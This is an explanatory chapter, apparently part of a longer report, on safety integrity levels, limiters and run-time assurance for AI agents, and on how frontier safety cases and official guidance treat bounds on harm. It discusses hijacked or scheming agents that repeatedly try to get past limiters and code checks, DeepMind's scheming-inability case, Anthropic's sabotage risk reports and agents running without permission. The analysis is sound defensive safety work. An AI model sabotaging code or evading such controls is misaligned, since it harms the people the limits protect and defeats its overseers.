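The worst-case figures for the refund agent assume that the payment service always enforces its caps. No protective device works every time, so a developer also has to decide how often a limiter may fail. Engineers in the chemical, rail and machinery industries specify how dependable a protective function must be using four grades called safety integrity levels (SILs). The levels come from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software.

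### From a hazard to a level

In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis determines what the protection must do. If someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. The risk assessment then determines how dependable this protection must be, based on how often people lift the cover and whether the blade would take off a hand or only bruise it. In the example, the protection needs SIL 2.

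The level applies to everything that helps stop the blade: the switch, the circuit, the motor and the brake. For a refund cap, it would also cover the database that stores the day's total. Suppliers quote SILs for individual components, but HSE warns that a company must still confirm the whole safety function achieves the level.

Engineers measure dependability in two ways. If the protection has to act no more than about once a year, they use the average probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often, or continuously, they use its rate of dangerous failures per hour. IEC (2003) gives these bands in IEC 61511, the version of the standard for chemical plants and similar industries:

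| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is about one failure in 11 years, and 10⁻⁹ is about one in 114,000 years.

For protection that rarely has to act, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula that leads from the tolerable risk to the level:

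permitted probability of failure = h / d

Here d is how many times a year the protection has to act, and h is how many times a year the company can tolerate the accident.

### A plant agent and a small tank

Suppose an agent controls how much of a toxic chemical a plant adds to a process, and about once a year it commands a dangerous dose. A limiter between the agent and the valve should block that dose. An overdose from the plant's large supply tank could kill a worker, but a small tank would hold too little of the chemical to cause more than a minor injury. The tolerable frequencies in this table are assumptions for the example, not official limits.

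| | Large tank | Small tank |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Death | Minor injury |
| Tolerable frequency | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 20 years |
| Permitted failures of the limiter | 2 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 20 demands |
| Level required | SIL 3 | SIL 1 |

The small tank physically bounds the harm, which allows the limiter to fail 250 times as often. IEC counts vessel size as a layer of protection in its own right. If an analysis calls for SIL 4, the highest level, IEC also recommends that engineers consider making the process inherently safer, as the small tank does, because such high performance is difficult to achieve and maintain.

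The company now depends on the tank, though. It still tolerates a death only once in 5,000 years, and the weaker limiter lets a dangerous dose through once in 20 years, so a lethal quantity may be available on at most 1 in 250 of those occasions (1/20 × 1/250 = 1/5,000). A small tank should easily meet this limit, as long as nobody replaces it with a larger one and no pump refills it during the dose.

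If the company used software to cap the dose instead of a small tank, the cap would be a second protective function. It would have to fail no more than once in 250 demands, which means SIL 2. IEC accepts a SIL 1 and a SIL 2 system together where the plant needs SIL 3, but they must not fail together. If both systems read the dose from one sensor, and the sensor is wrong on 1 in 1,000 demands, the pair fails at least five times as often as the company can tolerate, however good the rest of the equipment is.

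A limiter that rarely has to act can also break without anyone noticing. For a simple device that breaks at a constant rate of λ times a year, and that staff test every T years, the average probability of finding it broken when needed is about

λ × T / 2

A shut-off valve that sticks once in 100 years on average would fail on 1 in 200 demands if it were tested yearly, which is far too often for the large tank. Testing it every two weeks would reduce this to about 1 in 5,200, which is just good enough if nothing else in the limiter ever failed. With the small tank, yearly tests would be plenty.

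### How much credit the agent gets

The company might object that tests show its agent would command a dangerous dose only once in a thousand years. Process engineers have long faced similar claims about ordinary control systems, which run a plant from minute to minute. Unless the company builds the control system to the safety standard, IEC doesn't let it assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years.

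If the agent were given as much credit for reducing risk as an ordinary control system, the limiter for the large tank would be allowed to fail about once in 440 demands, which is SIL 2 instead of SIL 3. Better test results wouldn't lower the requirement any further. Telling the agent to double-check its own doses wouldn't help much either, because the IEC caps the risk reduction from an ordinary control system at less than a factor of ten. The IEC notes that the control system may have caused the problem in the first place.

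An AI agent probably deserves less credit than a conventional controller, because an attacker can hijack it. A hijacked agent could command a dangerous dose every minute. If each attempt had an independent 2-in-10,000 chance of getting past the limiter, the probability of at least one success within a week would be about 87%. The formula h / d doesn't work here because the attacker chooses d.

One remedy is to make the limiter lock the agent out after the first dangerous command, so that the agent gets one attempt per reset. IEC already has a similar requirement that a safety system which has put a process into a safe state must normally keep it there until someone resets it. Staff who reset the limiter without asking why it tripped would undo much of the benefit.

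The company could also use the hourly bands and assume that the agent is always trying to cause an accident, so that every dangerous breakdown of the limiter counts as one. One death in 5,000 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is SIL 3, and one minor injury in 20 years is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1. These are the same levels as before, but they no longer depend on how often the agent misbehaves, which fits a bounded-harm claim much better. However, this method suits a limiter that either works or is broken, not a filter that might miss any individual request.

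A safety case could claim little risk reduction from having a person approve each dose. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce that to 1 in 100. So a typical operator would not be dependable enough even for the small tank, and even the best would be far too unreliable for the large one. HSE's figures are for people responding to plant conditions. People who spend all day approving an agent's requests, nearly all of which are correct, may well do worse.

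### Switching to something simpler

Blocking an action is enough only if doing nothing is safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and some chemical reactions run out of control without constant cooling. For systems like these, engineers use run-time assurance, in which a simple system monitors a complex one and takes over when necessary.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simpler one that engineers can verify stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover. ASTM International, a standards body, applied the idea to drones in its 2017 standard F3269, which it later extended to other aircraft. The standard allows developers to use a function too complex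 to certify by the usual methods, provided that dependable components keep the aircraft within safe bounds.

The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to keep the system within its limit. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C, the agent can heat it by up to 2 degrees per second, and the backup needs 10 seconds to stop the rise. The monitor must hand over control before the reactor reaches 80°C. If the backup needed 20 seconds, the handover would have to happen before 60°C, and the agent would lose much of the temperature range in which it might be useful.

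ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, describes both this arrangement and a "safety cage" that holds an AI system's outputs within limits. The text is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report recommends a robust architecture over just improving the AI, but warns that crude limits can restrict an AI so much that it imitates the limiter, leaving little reason to use AI.

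The backup needs an integrity level too. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which depends heavily on supplies of electricity or water. If one power cut could disable both the normal controls and the emergency cooling, switching to the backup wouldn't help. A backup is usually easier to provide for an office agent. The shop could replace a misbehaving refund agent with a fixed rule that puts every complaint in a queue for staff, and the main drawback would be delay.

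### Where AI fits in the standards

TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. The first is by use:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety-related system in operation |
| B | Used only while developing such a system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of adequate separation |

The other classification sorts technology by how well engineers can assess it. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. A large language model probably belongs in Class III, because nobody can specify or check its behaviour well enough for the other two.

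The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives no known way to sufficiently reduce the risk from Class III technology at levels A to C. At level D, the existing standards suffice for all three classes. The text's example of level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, which seems to describe the plant agent. The company could argue for level D only if the limiter worked equally well however often the agent tried to exceed its limits. The lockout and the hourly calculation would both support that argument.

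TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is developing a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that goes further. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page at the German standards institute, Part 1 will include requirements for safety functions without AI that protect a system with AI. A limiter plays this role. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was at the committee-draft stage when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

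IEC 61508 is also changing. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition, which will replace the 2010 edition, closed on 13 November 2026, according to the listing for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). A draft from BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard directly to Class I software, and applies it to Class II software together with the extra requirements in TS 22440. A company that wants to deploy a language-model agent in a plant therefore still has to work out much of the argument itself.

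### Faults in the limiter's software

For software, SILs can't be measured failure rates, although they look like them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that hardware components fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the right conditions occur.

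Suppose a dose limiter mishandles negative numbers, so it fails on every negative dose and no others. If negative doses never arise in normal work, the limiter might pass millions of tests, but an attacker who discovers the flaw could get past it every time. Calling this a failure probability of one in a million would be badly misleading. According to IEC's own definition, systematic failures can't be quantified statistically.

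Engineers therefore rely on how the software was built. Khlaaf describes how developers use more rigorous techniques, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, at higher SILs. The level reflects how much care went into the software, and engineers infer from this that it will seldom fail. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not simply because they don't crash in tests.

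Testing alone can't establish extremely low failure rates for software, as the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in a 1993 article. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about 50%. Testers would therefore need to watch a program run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it will run for another billion.

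For the plant agent, the small tank greatly reduces the testing needed. By the same statistics as for the refund tests, the company needs about 15,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the limiter fails no more than 2 times in 10,000, but only 59 to be equally confident that it fails no more than 1 time in 20. Testing a physical valve 59 times is easy, but 15,000 tests at one a day would take 41 years.

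Software tests run much faster, so the company could send 15,000 excessive doses to a copy of the limiter overnight. But if all of them were positive numbers, the tests would not reveal the fault with negative ones. As with tests of the agent, the result holds only for demands like the ones tested.

A better reply is to make the limiter very simple. The IEC guide treats a system as low in complexity if engineers know how every component can fail and can fully determine what the system does when one does. Its example is a set of limit switches that cut the power to a motor. Engineers could build a dose limiter in much the same way, with little or no software.

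The agent can't go through the same process. Khlaaf points out that many of the techniques used to achieve a high SIL don't transfer to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. This is a good reason to assign the SIL to the limiter rather than the agent.

A high SIL doesn't show that a limiter can resist attack, so the safety case also needs evidence that the agent can't tamper with it. IEC 61508 doesn't cover the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from interfering with a safety system. Its third edition addresses security in the hazard and risk analysis but leaves the detailed requirements to other standards.

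### Why AI companies' levels are not SILs

Some AI companies also have numbered levels, which are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023 and modelled them on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's levels match the safeguards a model needs to its dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels mark the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks.

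A higher SIL means that a protective function fails less often, whereas a higher AI Safety Level means that a model is potentially more dangerous and needs stronger protection. Reaching a Critical Capability Level also indicates that the model may be dangerous, not how well its safeguards work. Both AI schemes are closer to the hazard analysis that precedes a SIL than to the SIL itself. Neither label comes with a failure probability, so a customer can't tell from it whether the safeguards stop 90% of attacks or all but one in a million.

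A SIL also applies to a particular function in a particular environment, while the companies' levels apply to a model that people may use for almost anything. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. She argues that developers should assess general-purpose models separately for each intended use.

A company could in principle set a SIL-style target for one of its safeguards. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a weapon, and the company can tolerate one success in 1,000 years. A filter that checks each request separately could then miss at most one attempt in a million. That is ten times stricter than the strictest SIL 4 figure for protection on demand, and people could rephrase their requests after every refusal.

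## How frontier AI safety cases and official guidance treat limits on harm

The shop's safety case rests on a cap that a payment service enforces. Safety cases for frontier models deal with much larger harms, and hardly any rest on a cap like that. Most are instead arguments that the model can't cause a catastrophe, or very probably won't.

### Four arguments from 2024

Besides the inability arguments discussed earlier, Clymer and colleagues described three others in *Safety Cases* (2024), and much later work builds on all four. If a model is too capable for an inability argument, the developer can argue that controls outside the model, such as monitoring and restricted access, would stop it from causing a catastrophe. The developer can also argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe even if it could, or defer to AI advisers that have already proved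 credible.

According to Feakins and colleagues, Clymer and colleagues define catastrophic harm as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Taken literally, a claim that no such catastrophe will happen also puts an upper limit on the harm from any one incident. But nothing keeps the harm below that limit if the argument for the claim is wrong. The shop loses at most $10,000 a day even if it is wrong about its agent, whereas the loss could be a billion dollars or far more if a developer is wrong about what a frontier model can do. The claim also doesn't rule out ten separate incidents that cost $900 million each.

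Feakins and colleagues object to the definition for a different reason. They note that safety engineers already treat a badly specified goal as a hazard. They ask whether it counts as one for an AI developer only when it might cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims in AI safety cases into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based groups, stressing that the groups overlap. An inability claim is clearly capability-based. The refund bound fits better as a constraint-based claim, because it concerns what the payment service allows rather than what the agent can devise.

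### Estimating the harm from misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which Clymer and other researchers wrote with staff of the UK AI Security Institute, quantifies harm. Its claim is that a chatbot's safeguards keep the risk from misuse low. Testers try to get around the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort this takes. The developer then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the required effort discourages misuse.

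As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack, and a successful attack does $10 million of damage on average. Without AI, 1 attempt in 500 succeeds, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. With an AI assistant that has no safeguards, 1 in 100 succeeds and the expected damage is $100 million a year. The assistant therefore adds $80 million a year in expected damage.

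| Attackers who give up on the assistant | Expected damage per year | Damage the assistant adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $80 million |
| Half | $60 million | $40 million |
| Nine in ten | $28 million | $8 million |

If the developer will accept at most $10 million a year, only the last row passes. The developer also has to keep testing after release, because if somebody publishes an easy way around the safeguards, the assistant could move from the last row to the second within hours. The developer would then have to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

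This is a limit on expected harm, so it has the weaknesses of other such limits. Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack or how quickly they would give up, and the calculated harm is proportional to the guess about how many would try. The calculation is still useful because a critic can point to a number that looks wrong and work out whether it matters. That is much harder to do when a developer says only that its safeguards are strong.

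### What Google DeepMind claimed about Gemini

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. It covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well behind the frontier. Their top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it was misaligned.

This sounds very like a bounded-harm claim, because both are supposed to hold even if the model misbehaves. But the argument behind it has no cap in it:

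1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly the ability to understand and use facts about its own circumstances.
2. Tests show that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini therefore can't cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) doubted both in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They set out to show that the system wasn't safe, to counter the developer's natural bias toward concluding that it was.

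The reviewers found that DeepMind's safety case never defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on one, DeepMind has to say which harms its case covers. To proceed, they counted a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They took these thresholds mainly from a scale that Britain's National Protective Security Authority uses to assess risks.

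It was also unclear where the model would run. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. A developer can't estimate exposure without settling this, because a bad change to Android could do far more damage than a bad change to an internal research tool.

### Whether severe harm needs a schemer

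The first premise is the weakest in the review. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. The company had privileged access to its customers' machines, and its ordinary checks failed, though nobody there was hiding anything. Barrett and colleagues conclude that mundane unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment.

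They also cite Knight Capital's trading losses, but this example is weaker than they suggest. Knight lost about $460 million, less than half of their $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike example is enough to support their point on its own.

DeepMind could answer that its case was about scheming, and an accident isn't scheming. That would defend only the narrower claim in the body of the paper, which often refers to severe harm "via scheming", and not the top-level claim, which covers severe harm of any kind. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that the broad wording was intentional, because oversight was supposed to prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The accident also casts some doubt on the narrower claim, because if one bad change can get past ordinary checks by mistake, a scheming model may need only one change that looks like a mistake.

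On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They thought the tests only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use, where it might have tools, memory and a long record of earlier work. DeepMind also expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, while its engineers tried to improve planning and awareness of context. Those abilities make a model more useful and also better at scheming.

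None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so the missing hazard analysis may exist unpublished. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it as research, so they judged it by the stricter standard for decisions. They praised the case as unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and that explicitness is partly why they could find so many problems.

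### A coding agent at a robot company

Some of the same researchers then tried to write a better case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. The company wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software.

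RobotCorp defines unacceptable harm as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products made with the agent. This is much stricter than the definitions for frontier models. The safety case's top-level claim is that the agent's work over three months has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing such harm. The case divides this probability among three causes.

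| Cause of harm | Permitted probability |
|---|---|
| People who misuse the agent | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 |

The three parts add up to 1 in 10,000. The researchers work out an argument only for the part about scheming and leave the other two to separate safety cases.

The draft makes an arithmetic mistake one level down. A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's own systems, for example by diverting money to buy computing power. The draft says it hasn't yet divided the 1 in 40,000 between these routes, but it then assigns all of it to the robots' code, which leaves nothing for RobotCorp's systems.

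### How RobotCorp would keep the probability down

The argument about the robots' code has three parts. The first is DeepMind's claim that Gemini can't scheme, which the researchers kept for the exercise but would remove from any later version. The other two are checks on the code before it enters the product and physical limits on the robots that apply whatever the code does.

Barrett and colleagues assume the checks face an adversary who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and can spread an attack over any number of small changes. They also assume the adversary can't alter the checking tools or the record of where each change came from. RobotCorp would block any change that doesn't match an approved request, run several different checking tools, and look for dangerous combinations of changes across the agent's whole history. Two people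 would review each safety-relevant change without first seeing the agent's explanation of it.

Suppose the agent is certain to try to sabotage the code, these checks miss 1 bad change in 100, and the robot's hardware fails to contain 1 in 400 of those that get through. The chance of harm from one attempt is 1 in 40,000 (1/100 × 1/400). But an agent with 100 attempts would have about a 1-in-400 chance of succeeding at least once, if the failures are independent. RobotCorp therefore needs the last of its planned controls, which suspends the agent and withdraws its recent code as soon as somebody confirms an attempt. Like the lockout on the dose limiter, this stops the agent from trying again. The chance of harm then stays very close to 1 in 40,000, provided staff confirm the first attempt before the agent makes a second.

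The physical limits are the only part of this case that resembles a harm bound. If a robot's arm can't push hard enough to injure anyone, the quality of its code matters much less. But the limits don't cover everything in the definition of harm, since RobotCorp could lose more than $10 million by recalling thousands of robots that had merely stopped working.

The researchers acknowledge that the case is unfinished. They haven't derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything, and nearly all the evidence for the new controls is still "to be gathered". They therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls. So 1 in 40,000 is a target, and nobody has shown that any coding agent meets it.

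They also observe that RobotCorp would have benefited from including a safety case for the model itself in its own safety case, and that frontier developers don't currently supply these to customers.

### Anthropic's ratings in words

Anthropic publishes "risk reports", which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. They are based on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that the company rewrote in February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

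One policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It doesn't define a substantial increase or set a maximum acceptable probability for such sabotage.

Anthropic had practised on this kind of argument before. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 reached almost the same words, "very low but not negligible", for Claude Opus 4.6. It makes four main claims:

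1. Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. Anthropic looked for such goals in Opus 4.6 and found no evidence of them.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that kind of search.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to get far against the company's monitoring and security.

The first two claims concern the model's goals, and the last two concern what it is unable to do. The argument includes monitoring and security only as obstacles to a model with limited abilities. They don't cap the harm if the model is more capable than Anthropic thinks.

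It is hard to see how such a ceiling could work here, because the harm is an increase in the probability of some other event. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month and covering the company's models as a whole, gives a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a very large increase. If the likelihood had been 2%, sabotage that raised it by 50% would bring it to 3%. Nobody could observe that change, so nobody could write a rule that blocks an action once the running total reaches half a percentage point.

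The same report rates four threats:

| Threat | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that advances too fast | Very low |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

For each risk, Anthropic considers both how much its systems add to what other developers already create and how much there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The second question matters because, if five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make little difference.

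Anthropic also concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, because the work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. As with ALARP, a company that earns money from its models isn't the best judge of whether it passes the test.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic then raised its estimate of sabotage risk twice. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August, the company's second full risk report raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason, including the break-ins during tests that it had believed were offline.

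The August report also downgraded Anthropic's February assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic made the change after discovering that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. The number of conversations doesn't show that any of them were dangerous, but the February assessment had relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. Similarly, the time limit in *Bounded Loops* existed in the settings but did nothing.

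*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic rated no listed threat above "low". Anthropic was less confident in its "low" rating for automated research because its models had become too capable for the best tests.

The change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a numerical threshold, so outsiders have nothing to check the rating against. Rating the risk in words is defensible, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues argued, and a figure such as 0.3% might only disguise a guess. Anthropic also changed its wording when the evidence got worse, while some precise-looking numbers stay the same when that happens. But readers can't tell from a rating in words how much worse things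 would have to get before Anthropic stopped.

### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports with access to material that Anthropic didn't publish. Its first review was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

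METR was much more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating. METR kept this conclusion in an updated version of the review.

The section METR criticised takes up about five pages, compared with about 45 on sabotage. Its main argument is that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research. The safeguards it lists are continuing to monitor the model's research abilities and to check for dangerous goals. These would help Anthropic notice if the argument stopped being true, but they wouldn't limit any harm that followed.

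METR's finding is about the argument rather than the risk, which may well have been very low. But a safety case is meant to give other people a reason to believe its conclusion, so an unsupported conclusion is a serious failure even if it is correct.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, according to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust didn't request a review of the August report.

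METR has also started to write its own assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start running without permission. Such an assessment avoids one problem with reviewing a developer's report, where the developer has already chosen the questions.

### Do these cases start too late?

Feakins and colleagues object that most frontier safety cases begin only once the model is finished. In other dangerous industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system.

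Feakins and colleagues give examples of what a developer could do earlier, such as removing material about weapons from the training data or, before choosing a new design, considering whether people could still follow the model's reasoning. Their own sketch of a safety case covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each, they ask what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

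They concede that the work they criticise doesn't ignore the issue. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps throughout a system's life, and Clymer and colleagues say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. Anthropic's risk reports also cover models the company uses only internally.

Lee and colleagues make a point about AI in general that offers a stronger reply to Feakins, though they did not intend it as one. Engineers specify what an aircraft should do and then build it, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. A list of hazards written before training will therefore have gaps, and much of the evidence has to come late. This is a reason to continue the analysis after training, not to delay starting it. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data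 and still test the finished model for abilities that nobody predicted.

The RobotCorp exercise partly supports Feakins and colleagues. The team couldn't make a convincing case for the agent as the company first proposed it. They made progress only by changing the system: they added the physical limits and the controls on code, and narrowed the agent's purpose. Those changes would have been much more expensive if RobotCorp had already installed the agent everywhere.

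The important early decisions for bounding harm are about access. A company can't change how someone else trained its model, but it can decide which accounts the agent can use before connecting them. If it gives the agent its customers' bank details before starting the safety case, it has already introduced the largest source of possible harm.

### Singapore's advice to bound the risks first

Only some official guidance addresses this decision. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority first published in January 2026, comes closest to a bounded-harm approach. The first of its four parts tells organisations to "assess and bound the risks upfront". They should consider what data and systems an agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. They should then limit its tools,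 access and autonomy before deploying it.

This is good advice and puts the limits in the right place, but it uses "bound" in a looser sense than "harm bound". The framework is voluntary and sets no maximum loss, and an organisation can follow it without adding up the harm its agent could do. The shop might remove the agent's access to bank details, require approval for large refunds and feel that it had bounded the risk, without knowing whether the worst day would cost $10,000 or $1 million. To find out, it would also have to calculate a harm bound.

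The advice is most useful for companies that deploy agents, because they control the permissions. European and American rules for frontier AI mostly address the companies that develop the models.

### Acceptable risk in the European code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to set criteria in advance for judging whether a serious risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if the risk meets them.

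Developers usually define tiers of risk for each threat. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities, though the developer may add other measures such as estimates of risk. It must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may underestimate the model. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer has to act, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market.

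The code requires a limit on acceptable risk but lets the developer propose it. A developer could include a maximum expected loss among its criteria, as the misuse case does, but it doesn't have to. Tiers based on capabilities lead naturally to inability arguments, because the simplest way to pass is to show that the model hasn't reached the next tier. The code doesn't cover the shop, because the shop didn't develop the model. The developer could follow the code fully even if the shop's refund agent, using a model well below every tier, paid out all the money in the till every day.

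### American thresholds

American state laws contain figures for harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, concerns the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Barrett and colleagues report the same two figures for New York's RAISE Act.

These figures determine which risks a law covers, but they don't limit how probable such an incident can be. The Californian act requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer that accepted a 1-in-100 chance of disaster could meet that requirement, as could one that accepted 1 in a million. An auditor could check whether each had followed its own published method, but the act provides no figure for deciding which of them was safe enough. Anthropic addresses the Californian definition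 in separate compliance documents, so the figures aren't used in the ratings in its risk reports.

At the federal level, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers ordinary uses of AI as well as frontier models. It is voluntary, and NIST states that it does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. A shop that followed it for the refund agent would get plenty of advice on identifying and measuring risks, but would have to set the $10,000 limit itself.
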